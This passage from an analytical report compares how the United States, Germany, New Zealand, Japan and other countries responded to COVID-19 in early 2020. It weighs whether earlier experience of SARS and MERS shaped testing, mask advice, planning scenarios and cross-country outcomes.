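Later outbreaks gave Americans more reasons to feel safe. The 2009 influenza pandemic killed about 12,500 people in the United States, fewer than seasonal influenza does in many years. In May 2014 hospitals in Indiana and Florida each found a patient with MERS. Both patients were health workers who had travelled from Saudi Arabia. Both recovered, and neither is known to have infected anyone. In South Korea a year later, by contrast, a single traveller started an outbreak of 186 cases.

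An Ebola case in Dallas in the autumn of 2014 should have been more worrying. A hospital sent home a man with a fever who had recently arrived from Liberia, and two nurses caught Ebola from him after he returned and was admitted. He died, but the outbreak went no further. The government responded by preparing specialist hospitals for Ebola patients and creating a global health security team in the National Security Council, which advises the president. As in the UK, these hospitals were suited to a few patients with an exotic disease, not to a large epidemic.

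Amesh Adalja, of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told KFF Health News that the country's 20-year run of good luck had produced a "false sense of security". Lawrence Gostin, a health law professor, compared these outbreaks to fire alarms without a fire. Their accounts fit research on near misses, which suggests that people often treat a lucky escape as proof that they are safe. But both were speaking with hindsight, so the remarks that other experts made in early 2020 are better evidence.

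On 24 January 2020 the infectious disease specialist William Schaffner called the risk to Americans "trivial" compared with influenza. On 2 March the vaccine scientist Paul Offit said he could not imagine the virus doing even a tenth of the damage that influenza does each year. Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, later defended colleagues who had expected something like SARS or MERS, calling their assumption reasonable given the evidence available in January. He argued that officials lose credibility if they treat every new germ as a national disaster.

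Fauci's defence is fair to the individuals, but officials in Taiwan also expected something like SARS, and they started boarding planes on 31 December. They thought of SARS as a disease that had killed dozens of people on the island and overwhelmed its hospitals, while officials in the United States thought of it as one that had gone away.

### The faulty CDC test

CDC confirmed the first American case on 20 January 2020, the same day that South Korea confirmed its own.

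| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 31 January 2020 | Government declares a public health emergency |
| 4 February | Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical tests, authorises CDC's test |
| 5–6 February | CDC starts sending test kits to public health laboratories |
| 12 February | CDC acknowledges that some laboratories cannot get the kits to work |
| 24 February | Association of public health laboratories asks the FDA to let its members use their own tests |
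| 26 February | Officials let laboratories leave out the part of the kit causing most of the trouble |
| 27 February | CDC widens its criteria for who can have a test |
| 29 February | FDA lets qualified laboratories use their own tests while they wait for approval |

Many laboratories got a positive signal from the kit even with clean water. CDC scientists later traced this to contamination of one component and a design flaw in another. Such mistakes can happen in any laboratory, but these did so much damage because almost nobody else was allowed to test.

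American hospital laboratories normally develop many of their own tests without asking the FDA. Once the government declared an emergency, they first needed emergency authorisation from the FDA, so a declaration meant to speed up the response made it harder for them to help. On 25 February, researchers in Seattle led by Helen Chu went ahead without permission and tested swabs they had collected for an influenza study. They found the virus in a teenager who had not travelled abroad.

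Because tests were scarce, CDC also limited testing for most of February, largely to people who had been to China or had been in contact with a known patient. A woman in California who fitted neither description waited days for a test, and CDC confirmed her infection only on 26 February. By 17 March the United States had tested at most 41,000 people and South Korea about 274,000, according to the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington.

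CDC had organised SARS testing in a similar way. In 2003 it first did the tests itself and later supplied materials to state laboratories, as Schrag and colleagues describe. In its laboratory plan for SARS, CDC relied on a test that it made and sent to selected public laboratories in nearly all states, and it acknowledged that kits were limited. The North Carolina Department of Health and Human Services, in its state plan *Laboratory Diagnosis*, asked doctors to follow CDC's case definitions to avoid wasting kits.

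This system worked well when there were only eight infections. CDC planned to help professional bodies check how well laboratories outside the public system could test for SARS, but this gave those laboratories no legal way to start testing in an emergency. South Korea had a similarly centralised system in 2015, and created a way to approve commercial tests only after that system proved slow during the MERS outbreak. Following the SARS guidance more closely would have given the United States more contact tracers and better quarantine plans, but it might not have prevented the testing failure.

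### The dispute over masks

On 29 February 2020 the US Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, told Americans to stop buying masks. He said masks were "NOT effective" at protecting the general public, but that health workers needed them. Both claims could be true, since hospital staff have closer contact with patients and are trained to wear respirators, but many people understandably found the message contradictory.

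Supply was a real concern, because the health department estimated in early March that the national stockpile held about 1% of the masks the country would need in a severe pandemic. Officials also had two scientific reasons, according to KFF Health News. They believed that only people with symptoms spread the virus, so healthy people did not need masks, and earlier studies had found masks ineffective against influenza. In a 2020 paper in CDC's journal, Jingyi Xiao and colleagues reviewed ten randomised trials and found no significant reduction in influenza among people told to wear masks.

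SARS, by contrast, offered weak evidence in favor of masks. A study of five Hong Kong hospitals, which participants discussed at the 2003 workshop, found no infections among staff who wore surgical masks or N95 respirators and a few among those who wore paper masks. CDC's 2004 guidance noted that some affected countries had required masks on public transport, and it listed masks among the measures a community could use during extensive spread. But CDC had no good evidence on how much masks had helped outside hospitals.

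CDC reversed its advice on masks on 3 April 2020, after evidence accumulated that people could spread the virus before they felt ill. George Gao, the head of China's disease control agency, had just told the journal *Science* that the failure to wear masks was the big mistake in the United States and Europe. WHO did not recommend masks for the general public in areas of wide spread until June. Some Western researchers argued that governments should recommend masks as a precaution without waiting for trials. Others feared that people would wear them badly or take more risks.

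Later trials did not fully support either side. In Denmark, Henning Bundgaard and colleagues gave surgical masks to half of about 6,000 volunteers. Infection rates were 1.8% in that group and 2.1% in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial did not measure whether masks protected other people. In Bangladesh, Jason Abaluck and colleagues promoted masks in some of 600 villages. Mask-wearing rose from 13% to 42%, and confirmed symptomatic infections fell by about 9%.

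Masks therefore probably helped somewhat, but they cannot explain much of the gap between the United States and Taiwan. In their early advice, officials wrongly presented weak evidence of a benefit as evidence of no benefit. They could have admitted the uncertainty and asked people to leave medical masks for hospitals. Until April, Singapore also told healthy people not to wear masks, so experience of SARS did not guarantee better advice.

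### The case that leadership mattered more

Many Americans blame President Donald Trump rather than any failure to learn from SARS. His administration disbanded the National Security Council's global health team in 2018, and the Wilson Center argues that this team could have used the president's authority to lead the work on testing. In public Trump said the virus would disappear by April and was no worse than influenza, although on 7 February 2020 he told the journalist Bob Woodward that it was deadlier than even severe influenza. In March he told Woodward he had wanted to play it down. The Wilson Center cites a poll in which 60% of Americans had little or no trust in what he said about the virus.

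Comparison with other rich countries supports part of this case. A commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* estimated in 2021 that the United States would have had about 40% fewer COVID-19 deaths if its death rate had matched the average of the other G7 countries. Most of those countries had also escaped SARS, so a lack of experience with SARS cannot explain the gap. The commission blamed Trump, but also decades of worsening health and weak social policy under earlier presidents.

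Leadership is less convincing as an explanation for February 2020. The contaminated test came from CDC's laboratory, and the rules that held back other laboratories predated Trump. Many leading experts also underestimated the virus, and KFF Health News points out that Trump picked up many of their remarks. Britain had a different government and a working test but also ran out of testing capacity in March. Preparedness had also begun to decline long before 2017. Céline Gounder, who advised President-elect Joe Biden on the pandemic, described a cycle in which funding rose after the 2001 attacks and then fell sharply.

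A president who took the threat seriously could still have shortened the delay. The FDA made its change of 29 February without a new law, so it could have let other laboratories start testing several weeks earlier if someone with authority had insisted. South Korea depended less on such a decision because its officials had already created and practised the approval process. Missed lessons from SARS and MERS probably explain much of the slow start, while political leadership explains more of what happened in the following months, when every country knew how dangerous the virus was.

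## Germany and New Zealand: spared countries that adapted in early 2020

Germany had nine probable SARS cases in 2003 and New Zealand had one, with no deaths in either country. When COVID-19 arrived, both had national plans for an influenza pandemic, as Britain and the United States did. Yet Germany and New Zealand had much lower death rates in the first wave. By the end of June 2020, New Zealand had recorded about four COVID-19 deaths per million people and Germany about 110, compared with more than 350 in the United States and around 600 in Britain.

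German officials had studied SARS closely but changed little as a result. In 2020, Germany got more help from a virologist who had worked on SARS and from a large laboratory network it already had for other reasons. New Zealand learned mainly from China's response to COVID-19, and it had a few weeks to act because the virus arrived late.

### The Modi-SARS scenario

In 2012 German officials worked out what might happen if a virus like SARS, but harder to contain, reached their country. The Robert Koch Institute (RKI), the national public health agency, led the work and modelled the epidemic. Parliament published the results in January 2013 as paper 17/12051, the federal government's *Bericht zur Risikoanalyse im Bevölkerungsschutz 2012* (Bundesregierung, 2013).

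The planners called their invented virus "Modi-SARS" and gave it almost all the properties of SARS. The main change was that patients became infectious as soon as they had symptoms, which left doctors less time to isolate them.

In the scenario, the virus passes from wild animals to people at markets in Southeast Asia in February, and nobody recognises the danger for several weeks. Ten infected travellers bring it to Germany. One works at a trade fair in a northern city, and another is a student returning to a southern university town after a semester in China. Each patient infects three others on average, at intervals of three days, and a tenth of those who fall ill die. The authorities start quarantine, school closures and other measures only after ten people have died. Survivors can catch a mutated form of the virus about a year later, and a vaccine takes three years.

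| Wave | Days | People who fall ill | Most people ill at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1–411 | 29 million | about 6 million |
| Second | 412–692 | 23 million | about 3 million |
| Third | 693–1,052 | 26 million | about 2.3 million |

At least 7.5 million of 80 million people die. At the peak of the first wave, more than four million patients need hospital beds in a country that has 500,000 of them. Masks, disinfectants and medicines run short because manufacturers cannot keep up with demand.

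The planners cited Fraser and colleagues' work on controllable outbreaks when they wrote that isolation would have only a limited effect. But by the rule in that work, Modi-SARS was easier to contain than COVID-19. Its patients infect almost nobody before they have symptoms, so isolation that blocked just over two thirds of transmission would have ended the outbreak. The planners assumed that all their measures together would cut the number of people each patient infects by 47%, from 3 to 1.6. In their model, this delays the first peak from about day 170 to day 300, which leaves time to make protective equipment but cannot stop the epidemic. Like their British counterparts, they were planning for mitigation.

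They did take the threat from a new coronavirus far more seriously than British planners did. They chose a SARS-like virus because SARS had quickly pushed very different health systems to their limits. They also cited Toronto, where one hotel guest had started a chain of 225 infections, as evidence that such an epidemic could easily strike a rich country with good health care. The planners presented the 7.5 million deaths as a plausible worst case rather than a forecast, and they expected such an event only once in 100 to 1,000 years.

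### How the government used the analysis

The scenario was meant to inform others' decisions. Germany's constitution makes the federal government responsible for protecting civilians in war, while the 16 states are responsible for disaster protection and for health precautions against a pandemic. In July 2020, in reply to questions from the opposition Left party, the federal government could not name any state that had used the analysis to assess its own risks. The federal parliament's interior committee had put the report on its agenda three times in 2013 and discussed it once, on 17 June.

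The one concrete result the reply identified was that officials had drawn on the scenario for a 2017 law that lets the agriculture ministry control food production and distribution in a crisis. When asked about stocks of masks and disinfectants, the government pointed to the states' responsibilities and added that the report was public, so any company could have read it. The head of a trade association for disinfectant makers had said on television that the analysis never reached them.

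Germany's national pandemic plan remained a plan for influenza. In May 2020 the interior ministry said that officials had revised it partly in light of the Modi-SARS analysis, but gave no example of a change (Bundesregierung, *Korrekturmaßnahmen zum Bevölkerungsschutz in Pandemiefällen*, 2020). A month earlier the health ministry had attributed the plan's thorough revision to the 2009 influenza pandemic and to exercises. According to Hall and Scheuermann, in *Die Krise des Szenarios*, planners who imagined an influenza pandemic had given a mainly coordinating role to the local health offices that had to trace contacts in 2020.

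The scenario also did not make ministers noticeably quicker to see the danger. On 28 January 2020 the health minister, Jens Spahn, said the risk to people in Germany remained low. On 5 February Achim Theiler, who ran a company selling hygiene products, emailed Spahn to warn that buyers were snapping up masks. He got no answer, because the government does not generally reply to open letters. The ministry did discuss supplies with manufacturers and hospitals on 14 February.

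The government later argued that Modi-SARS differed substantially from the real virus, and COVID-19 did kill a far smaller share of the people who caught it. But seven years earlier, German officials had predicted a mask shortage that did not depend on how deadly the virus was. As with Exercise Alice in Britain, they identified the problem but did not assign anyone to solve it.

### Christian Drosten's test

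The virologist Christian Drosten also brought experience of SARS to Germany's response. In 2003 he worked at a tropical medicine institute in Hamburg, where he helped discover the SARS virus and produced a rapid test for it 11 days after WHO's second alert. By 2020 he worked at the Charité, Berlin's university hospital, and was a leading developer of tests for new viruses.

Chinese researchers published the genome of the new virus on Friday 10 January 2020. A magazine profile, *Christian Drosten*, describes how Drosten's team worked on a test through the weekend, using samples of SARS and other coronaviruses. They had no sample of the new virus, so they relied on its close genetic relationship to SARS and on synthetic genetic material. *Detection of 2019 novel coronavirus (2019-nCoV) by real-time RT-PCR* (2020) reports that they checked the test against 297 patient samples containing other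 respiratory viruses, to make sure it would not confuse them with the new one.

Drosten explained in the Associated Press' *German researchers develop first test for new virus from China* (2020) that other laboratories with SARS control samples in stock could use them to diagnose the new disease, which would shorten the wait for a working test. A control sample lets staff check that a test detects what it should.

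Bavaria's state health laboratory ordered the ingredients for its tests in the fourth week of January and ran the first ones on 27 January, the day doctors diagnosed Germany's first case. American public laboratories were then still waiting for kits from the CDC.

This is a clear example of knowledge from SARS surviving in a spared country. Drosten had worked on SARS, and his knowledge lasted because he kept working on new viruses for the next 17 years. The American vaccine researchers kept their knowledge in the same way. But the test alone cannot explain why Germany did better than Britain, because Drosten published it for everyone and Britain had a reliable test of its own in January.

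### Testing in more than 100 laboratories

Germany's advantage was the number of laboratories that could run a test. In April 2020, the health ministry wrote in the federal government's *Vorbereitungen auf gesundheitliche Notsituationen* that Germany had long had very large laboratory capacity. This capacity was spread across the country, so laboratories could quickly introduce tests for a new virus.

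Seifried and Hamouda (2020), in *Erfassung der SARS-CoV-2-Testzahlen in Deutschland*, collected figures from laboratories for the RKI:

| Week in 2020 | Laboratories reporting their capacity | Tests they could run per day |
|---|---|---|
| 2–8 March | 28 | 7,115 |
| 9–15 March | 93 | 31,010 |
| 16–22 March | 111 | 64,725 |
| 23–29 March | 113 | 103,515 |

Part of the early rise came from more laboratories sending in figures. But after the second week, the number of laboratories grew by about a fifth while their capacity more than tripled, so most of that increase was real. In the week of 9 March, when Britain stopped community testing, the laboratories ran 127,457 tests, more than four times as many as Britain had run in total by then. They ran 348,619 the following week.

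The laboratories did much of the organising themselves. ALM, an association of medical laboratories, started surveying its members' capacity in February and updated the figures every Monday. ALM's chairman, Michael Müller, compared German capacity favourably with South Korea's much-quoted figures in the association's *SARS-CoV-2-Tests ressourcenorientiert einsetzen* (2020). Germany did have more capacity by late March, but South Korea had been testing on a large scale since February.

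It also helped that the government decided in February that statutory health insurance would pay for outpatient tests, according to the health ministry's briefing *Testen, testen, testen* (2020). By mid-April about 150 laboratories had run more than 1.7 million tests. The 20 largest ran about half of them, so testing was less evenly spread than the government's praise for a decentralised system might suggest, but it was still much harder to overwhelm than a single central laboratory would have been.

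Germany seems to owe little of this to SARS. The Modi-SARS planners expected laboratories to keep working, but they gave the subject a single line and did not estimate how many tests the country might need. South Korea had to create a way to bring in private laboratories after its MERS outbreak, whereas German laboratories were already part of ordinary medical care. There is also little sign that Germany was copying East Asia. As of May 2020, the government knew of no scientific exchange about COVID-19 between the RKI and Taiwan's health authorities.

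### New Zealand's influenza plan

New Zealand had neither Germany's laboratories nor a scenario like Modi-SARS. It entered 2020 with an influenza plan that its health ministry had revised in 2017. Michael Baker, an epidemiologist at the University of Otago, classifies it as a mitigation plan in his slides (Baker 2020). New Zealand followed the plan until mid-March.

New Zealand's plan also had early phases called "keep it out" and "stamp it out". Officials found these useful at the start of the pandemic, according to a summary of the Royal Commission's findings by The Spinoff, a New Zealand news site. They had some basis for border controls and for stamping out clusters, even though the planners expected these measures to give way to mitigation. Britain's 2011 strategy did not aim to keep a pandemic virus out or stamp it out.

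In other ways, New Zealand was no better prepared. The country's Office of the Auditor-General later found that nobody was properly accountable for adequate planning, that agencies had little capacity to prepare, and that the plan had "limited applicability" to the new virus. It also found that officials acted early.

### What Michael Baker took from China

China concealed its SARS outbreak in 2003, but in 2020, after a bad start in Wuhan, it brought COVID-19 under control. That February, WHO sent international experts to study the Chinese response with local colleagues. This WHO-China Joint Mission published its report at the end of the month, as New Zealand found its first case. Bruce Aylward, who led the international team, told the press there was "no question" that China's approach had changed the course of the epidemic.

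Baker assumed that the WHO would now advise every country to follow China's example. He was amazed when it did not, and started lobbying his own government to aim for elimination (Spinney, 2021, *How elimination versus suppression became Covid's cold war*). Elimination means reducing a disease to zero within a country or region, rather than worldwide, which is called eradication.

The Chinese result undermined the main reason for choosing mitigation, the belief that nobody could stop a pandemic. China had pushed back an outbreak in a city of 11 million people after the virus had spread widely. So COVID-19 did not behave like influenza, and a country with only a few cases should find it much easier to control. Results elsewhere in Asia supported this. Taiwan and Singapore had kept cases low, and Vietnam, a much poorer country, was using quarantine, contact tracing and school closures while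 it still had few infections.

There were reasons to be cautious about the Joint Mission's report. *Emails raise questions about China's sway over first WHO mission on COVID-19*, an article by the American campaign group U.S. Right to Know, cites emails showing that Aylward and another member had raised concerns with CDC about China's response or data. Aylward did not mention these concerns at the press conference. The emails are redacted, so it is unclear how serious the concerns were. But Baker's argument did not depend on every Chinese figure being right, because Taiwan had also contained the virus and had no reason to make Beijing look good.

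On 23 March, with about 100 cases and no deaths, New Zealand's government decided on a rapid national lockdown. According to Baker, it effectively adopted elimination with that decision. He and his colleagues set out the strategy in the *New Zealand Medical Journal* on 3 April, after the government had acted. On 8 June the country reported that it had no active cases.

New Zealand took the goal of elimination from Asia more than it took Asia's methods. It had not spent years building a system like Taiwan's or South Korea's, so it used a strict lockdown to stop the spread while officials expanded testing and tracing. Its weaknesses also made elimination more attractive, because its hospitals might not have coped with a large epidemic. According to The Spinoff's summary, the government took into account a shortage of health workers and the poorer health of Māori and Pacific people.

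### The Royal Commission's verdict

New Zealand's Royal Commission of Inquiry COVID-19 Lessons Learned judged the country's early strategy a success in its first main report, *Whītiki Aotearoa* (2024). The first of the report's six lessons for the next pandemic is to look after all aspects of people's lives. Baker, Kvalsvig and colleagues (2024), in *The Covid inquiry report is an excellent guide*, welcomed the commission's finding that elimination had been a major strength. They had proposed that strategy, but the commission was independent of them. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre pointed out that New Zealand's lockdowns were strict but shorter than those in many other countries, and that its children missed fewer days of school.

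New Zealand's difficulties came later, when more transmissible variants were reaching a population tired of restrictions. The second report from the Royal Commission of Inquiry COVID-19 Lessons Learned (2026) covers this period, from February 2021 to October 2022. Like Hong Kong, New Zealand had managed to keep the virus out before it had a clear plan for how to stop doing so. The commission now recommends planning in advance for the end of an elimination strategy, a proposal Baker welcomed in New Zealand Doctor's *Covid inquiry phase two* (2026).

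### Time, borders and luck

New Zealand was lucky in its timing and location. It confirmed its first case four weeks after Britain did, so it could watch Italy's hospitals fill up before it had to decide how to respond. It is also remote, and it closed its border to most foreigners on 19 March. Samoa, Tonga and the Cook Islands kept the virus out mainly by closing theirs. Britain is an island too, but by then far more travellers had brought the virus there.

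Still, the difference in timing was smaller than it looks. New Zealand and Britain announced their lockdowns on the same day. Britain had 590 confirmed cases, or about nine per million people, when it gave up community testing on 12 March. New Zealand had about 20 per million when it chose elimination. Britain was missing many more infections, so its real epidemic was probably larger. But the official figures ministers had that day did not show that containment was hopeless.

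Germany's laboratories help explain its result in the first wave, which a late start or closed borders cannot. Germany found its first case before Britain did, borders nine countries, and had a pandemic plan that advised against closing borders completely. Testing was only one influence on how many people died, however, and Germany also restricted public life in March. Its advantage did not last, since many more people died the following winter than in the first wave.

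Germany is therefore a weak case of vicarious learning. Drosten's team used its knowledge of SARS well, but the government did little with its own SARS scenario, and the laboratories would have existed without it. New Zealand is a stronger case, because Baker and his colleagues saw another country's result, understood why it undermined their plan, and persuaded their government to change strategy within weeks.

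But New Zealand was learning from the 2020 pandemic itself rather than from SARS. It could do so because the virus took weeks to arrive, and by then China's results were visible. Time alone was not enough, since British and American officials could read the same Joint Mission report while they still had few confirmed cases. New Zealand's government also had to be willing to abandon its plan.

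## What cross-country studies show about SARS experience

Germany, New Zealand and Canada complicate the idea that a country prepares for epidemics only after suffering one. A few national histories cannot show how often that idea holds, so several groups of researchers have compared many countries at once. They mostly find that places with SARS experience paid attention sooner in 2020 and were readier to act. But few places had a real SARS outbreak, and almost all of them are in East Asia, so it is hard to separate the effect of SARS from that of other things these places share.

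### Web searches in late January 2020

*Combating the COVID-19 pandemic* (Ru, Yang and Zou, 2020) measured how often people searched Google for "SARS" and "coronavirus" from 20 to 31 January 2020. China had just confirmed that the new virus passed between people, but most other countries had no known cases. The study covers 178 countries and territories, 28 of which had SARS cases in 2003 and ten of which had SARS deaths. It leaves out mainland China, which bans Google.

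Google scores each place from 0 to 100 by the share of its searches that use a given word. The average score for "SARS" was 2.6. Ru and colleagues adjusted for population, size of the economy, trade with China and current COVID-19 cases, and found that places with SARS cases scored about 6 points higher than the rest, and places with SARS deaths about 14 points higher. For "coronavirus", which averaged 9.2, places with SARS deaths scored about 17 points higher.

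A few very high scores strongly influence these results. Three quarters of the places scored 1 or less for "SARS", and the researchers entered a zero wherever Google had too little data. The pattern held when they sorted the scores into five bands, which limits the influence of extreme values.

Investors seem to have reacted in the same way. According to *What Do We Learn from SARS-CoV-1 to SARS-CoV-2* (2020), stock markets in countries that had suffered from SARS fell faster and further in late January, while others did not start falling until late February. However, many East Asian companies depend heavily on China, so their investors had reason to worry even without memory of SARS.

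### How quickly governments imposed restrictions

The second part of the study by Ru and colleagues is a duration analysis, a method medical researchers use to study how long patients survive. It measures the time from a country's first confirmed COVID-19 case until its government imposes the strictest form of a measure, such as closing every school. For each day before a government acts, the model estimates the chance that it will act that day, and how much this chance rises as cases increase. The analysis covers six measures in 142 countries, using data up to 10 May 2020.

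Their estimates imply that each doubling of known cases raised the daily chance of closing all schools by about 50% in places without SARS deaths and by about 150% in places with them. The other five measures, which included closing workplaces and restricting travel, showed the same pattern. The working paper puts the differences at 65% to 195%, but the researchers calculated these figures by dividing one estimated effect by another, so these figures do not measure how much faster anyone acted.

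Strict measures are also an imperfect sign of learning. Taiwan did not close its businesses or schools in the first wave, because it had the virus under control without doing so. *The global viralization of policies to contain the spreading of the COVID-19* found that countries with better-prepared health systems tended to close schools later, perhaps because they had a better idea of when they needed to. The six measures also exclude testing and tracing, the part of the SARS response that Western countries most lacked. A short St. Louis Fed article, *Learning from Experience* (2020), concluded that countries affected by SARS appear to have been quicker to test and to restrict travel.

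The working paper also reported that places with SARS deaths had 59% fewer COVID-19 cases per person from 11 March to 11 May, and a 25% lower death rate among known patients. These figures compare simple averages, with no adjustment for age, wealth or anything else. The abstract of the published version, Ru, Yang and Zou (2021), in *Combating the COVID-19 Pandemic*, no longer mentions case numbers or deaths. It keeps the findings on searches and restrictions, and adds that people in countries with SARS experience complied better with distancing rules.

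### The ten places with SARS deaths

Five of the ten places in the study's group with SARS deaths had only eight deaths between them: two each in Malaysia, the Philippines and Thailand, and one each in France and South Africa. The other five are Hong Kong, Canada, Taiwan, Singapore and Vietnam. It seems unlikely that a single death in 2003 changed how the French government behaved in 2020.

The larger group, countries that had SARS cases, includes the United States, Britain and Germany, which would ideally count as spared in this comparison. It also includes South Korea because of its three SARS cases, but South Korea's much worse experience of MERS does not affect the grouping.

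Because closeness to China might explain their results, Ru and colleagues repeated the analysis without Asia. They still found more searching and a stronger response to rising cases in places with SARS deaths, but the only such countries outside Asia were Canada, France and South Africa. In their model, each doubling of cases multiplied the daily chance of closing schools by more than nine in these three countries and by less than two elsewhere. An effect that large probably reflects when three particular governments closed their schools. It also fits badly with Canada's history, since the country's public health agency rated the impact of the virus as low until mid-March.

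Leaving out Asia works better for the larger group, because about 15 countries outside Asia had SARS cases. But most of these are rich countries with busy airports. Heavy air traffic made a country more likely to import a SARS case in 2003 and gave its people more reason to look up a new virus in 2020. Adjusting for population and the size of the economy only partly corrects for this.

A later regression, *The determinants of COVID-19 morbidity and mortality across countries*, also found better outcomes in places with SARS experience. But those places had more cases in the first seven weeks, up to 11 March 2020, possibly because the study included China. The apparent benefit of SARS experience therefore depends on the period studied and the countries included.

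### Four East Asian governments and Israel

Feitelson and colleagues instead studied five places in detail, comparing South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Hong Kong with Israel. Israel is also small, densely populated and easy to close off, but it had no outbreak of SARS or MERS. It could have learned either from East Asia or from its own extensive experience with other emergencies, especially rocket attacks.

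They found little sign of either. Israel's law on epidemics dated from 1940, and its public health service had been short of staff for decades. Officials had listed a pandemic among the threats to the country and held several tabletop exercises, but did not get the money or the new structures they needed. When COVID-19 arrived, the government put its National Security Council in charge and left out the agency it had created to manage emergencies. The government had no electronic contact-tracing system of its own, so it used the secret service.

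After six months of COVID-19, Israel had 41.2 deaths per million people, compared with 5.61 in South Korea and 0.29 in Taiwan, even though Israel found its first case a month later than the others and used the harshest restrictions. Singapore had more known infections per million people than Israel (7,893 compared with 4,356) because of outbreaks in its dormitories. Feitelson and colleagues conclude that governments learned from their own epidemics but not from other countries' epidemics or from other kinds of emergency.

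The study explains Israel's weaknesses well, but one spared country cannot support a general claim. New Zealand is also small, centrally governed and easy to close off. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020) gives New Zealand's death rate on 15 May 2020 as 4.36 per million, slightly lower than South Korea's 5.07. If Feitelson and colleagues had chosen New Zealand instead of Israel, the death rates would have suggested that experience made no difference. Israel's rate that day was 30.62 per million, far below Britain's 495.15.

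Feitelson and colleagues also argue that governments changed most where people had criticised their handling of the earlier epidemic. This fits South Korea, where the reforms followed months of public anger over MERS. But they go too far in saying that Singapore, whose response to SARS people saw as a success, found no need to change its structures, since it built a laboratory, a hospital and a network of reserve clinics.

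### Whom governments copied in March 2020

Governments did copy one another once the pandemic was under way. *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries* (Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues, 2020) covers 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, from 15 January to 30 March 2020. Almost 80% adopted the same four measures within two weeks in March, although their epidemics were at different stages and their hospitals differed widely.

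The governments mainly followed their neighbours. Sebhatu and colleagues divided the countries into six regions: four parts of Europe, the Americas, and Asia-Pacific. Each time a country adopted a measure, the adoption rate among the others in its region rose by about 32%. Counting adoptions across the whole OECD instead gave similar but weaker results. A country's death toll was a poor predictor of when its government would act. More democratic countries were slower to act but more sensitive to their neighbours' actions.

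Some of this may not have been copying, because neighbouring countries often catch an epidemic at about the same time, and governments across Europe were watching the same pictures from Italian hospitals. The study also could not detect countries copying Taiwan, Singapore, Hong Kong or China, because none of them belongs to the OECD. Sebhatu and colleagues tried to include SARS experience, defined as more than 100 cases, but Canada was the only OECD country that qualified.

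Even so, the finding fits what European governments did in March 2020. The measures that spread needed little preparation, such as school closures, which a government can copy from a neighbour in a day. Laboratories like South Korea's take longer to build. *Timing, extent and outcomes of public health measures in the first wave*, an Israeli comparison of about 50 countries, found that more than 90% closed their borders and schools and cancelled mass events. A country's wealth and its levels of democracy and trust made no clear difference to which measures it adopted.

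### The Global Health Security Index

In October 2019, two months before Wuhan announced its pneumonia cases, three organisations published the Global Health Security Index, the first detailed ranking of how well 195 countries could handle an epidemic. They were the Nuclear Threat Initiative (a security charity), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit (a research company). The United States came first with 83.5 points out of 100 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9, while the world average was about 40. In June 2020, Yamey and Wenham wrote in *Time* that the top two were among the world's biggest failures against COVID-19.

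The United States came first in four of the index's six categories: prevention, early detection, health systems and compliance with international norms. The UK came first for rapid response, with 91.9 points. The scores are based on public information about each country's capacities, such as laboratories, surveillance systems and trained epidemiologists. That method favours rich countries that document their arrangements well, and it reveals little about how those arrangements would work under pressure.

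*The U.S. and COVID-19*, an April 2020 response from the GHS Index's makers, stressed that a top rank had never meant a country was ready. It explained that the high American score for detection did not account for testing by individual states or how they reported results nationally. The index had also recorded serious American weaknesses, including a rank of 175th for access to health care and a score of zero for public confidence in government. Strong marks elsewhere outweighed these in the overall score.

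The table combines the index ranks and early death rates from Abbey and colleagues with SARS deaths from WHO's final count.

| Country | Index rank, 2019 | SARS deaths, 2003 | COVID-19 deaths per million, 15 May 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 4 | 0 | 3.84 |
| New Zealand | 35 | 0 | 4.36 |
| Slovakia | 52 | 0 | 4.95 |
| South Korea | 9 | 0 (38 from MERS in 2015) | 5.07 |
| Japan | 21 | 0 | 5.61 |
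| Israel | 54 | 0 | 30.62 |
| Germany | 14 | 0 | 93.38 |
| Canada | 5 | 43 | 144.98 |
| United States | 1 | 0 | 259.53 |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 0 | 495.15 |

Neither the index nor SARS deaths predict much here. But the table leaves out Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore, which have the most relevant experience, because they are not in the OECD. The index also did not rate Taiwan or Hong Kong.

Abbey and colleagues ranked 36 OECD countries by cases, deaths, recoveries and tests, and compared that ranking with the index. The correlation was −0.41, so countries with better index scores tended to do worse. The ranking is rough, however. It gives recovery rates as much weight as deaths, though those rates run from under 1% in Britain to an impossible 124% in New Zealand. It also uses data from a single day in May, when some epidemics had barely started.

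*Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) later reached the opposite conclusion for the world as a whole. Some of the researchers worked on the index. They used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected from earlier years, and adjusted them for the age of each population. Countries with higher scores had lower mortality, even after accounting for national income. Earlier comparisons had made well-prepared countries look worse than they were, according to CIDRAP's *Study finds strong link between pandemic preparedness and fewer COVID deaths*, because these countries tend to have older populations and to count their dead more completely.

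The two results are compatible. An index can distinguish a country with good laboratories from one with hardly any, but still fail to predict which of two rich countries will use its laboratories in time. That prediction is what matters when comparing Britain with South Korea.

### Japan

Japan's record is hard to reconcile with the idea that a country must suffer an epidemic before it can handle one. Japan had no probable SARS cases in WHO's final count and no MERS outbreak. It found its first COVID-19 case in mid-January 2020, earlier than any country in Europe, and its population is one of the oldest in the world. Yet by 15 May, Britain had almost 90 times as many COVID-19 deaths per person as Japan.

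Mass testing does not explain Japan's result. By then Japan had tested 1.8 people per thousand, compared with about 14 in South Korea and 24.5 in Britain. Japan had the fewest known cases per person in the OECD, partly because it tested so few people. It probably missed some deaths too, but hardly enough to explain such a large gap in deaths.

So something other than SARS experience kept deaths low in Japan, and it may have helped Japan's neighbours too. One possibility is public behaviour. Sachs (2021), in *Reasons for Asia-Pacific Success in suppressing COVID-19*, cites surveys in which people across the region started wearing masks earlier than Europeans and Americans and were more afraid of catching the virus. If such habits mattered and did not come from SARS, studies that compare East Asia with the West overstate the effect of SARS. But South Korea's MERS outbreak showed that these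 habits could not replace a working system for finding cases.

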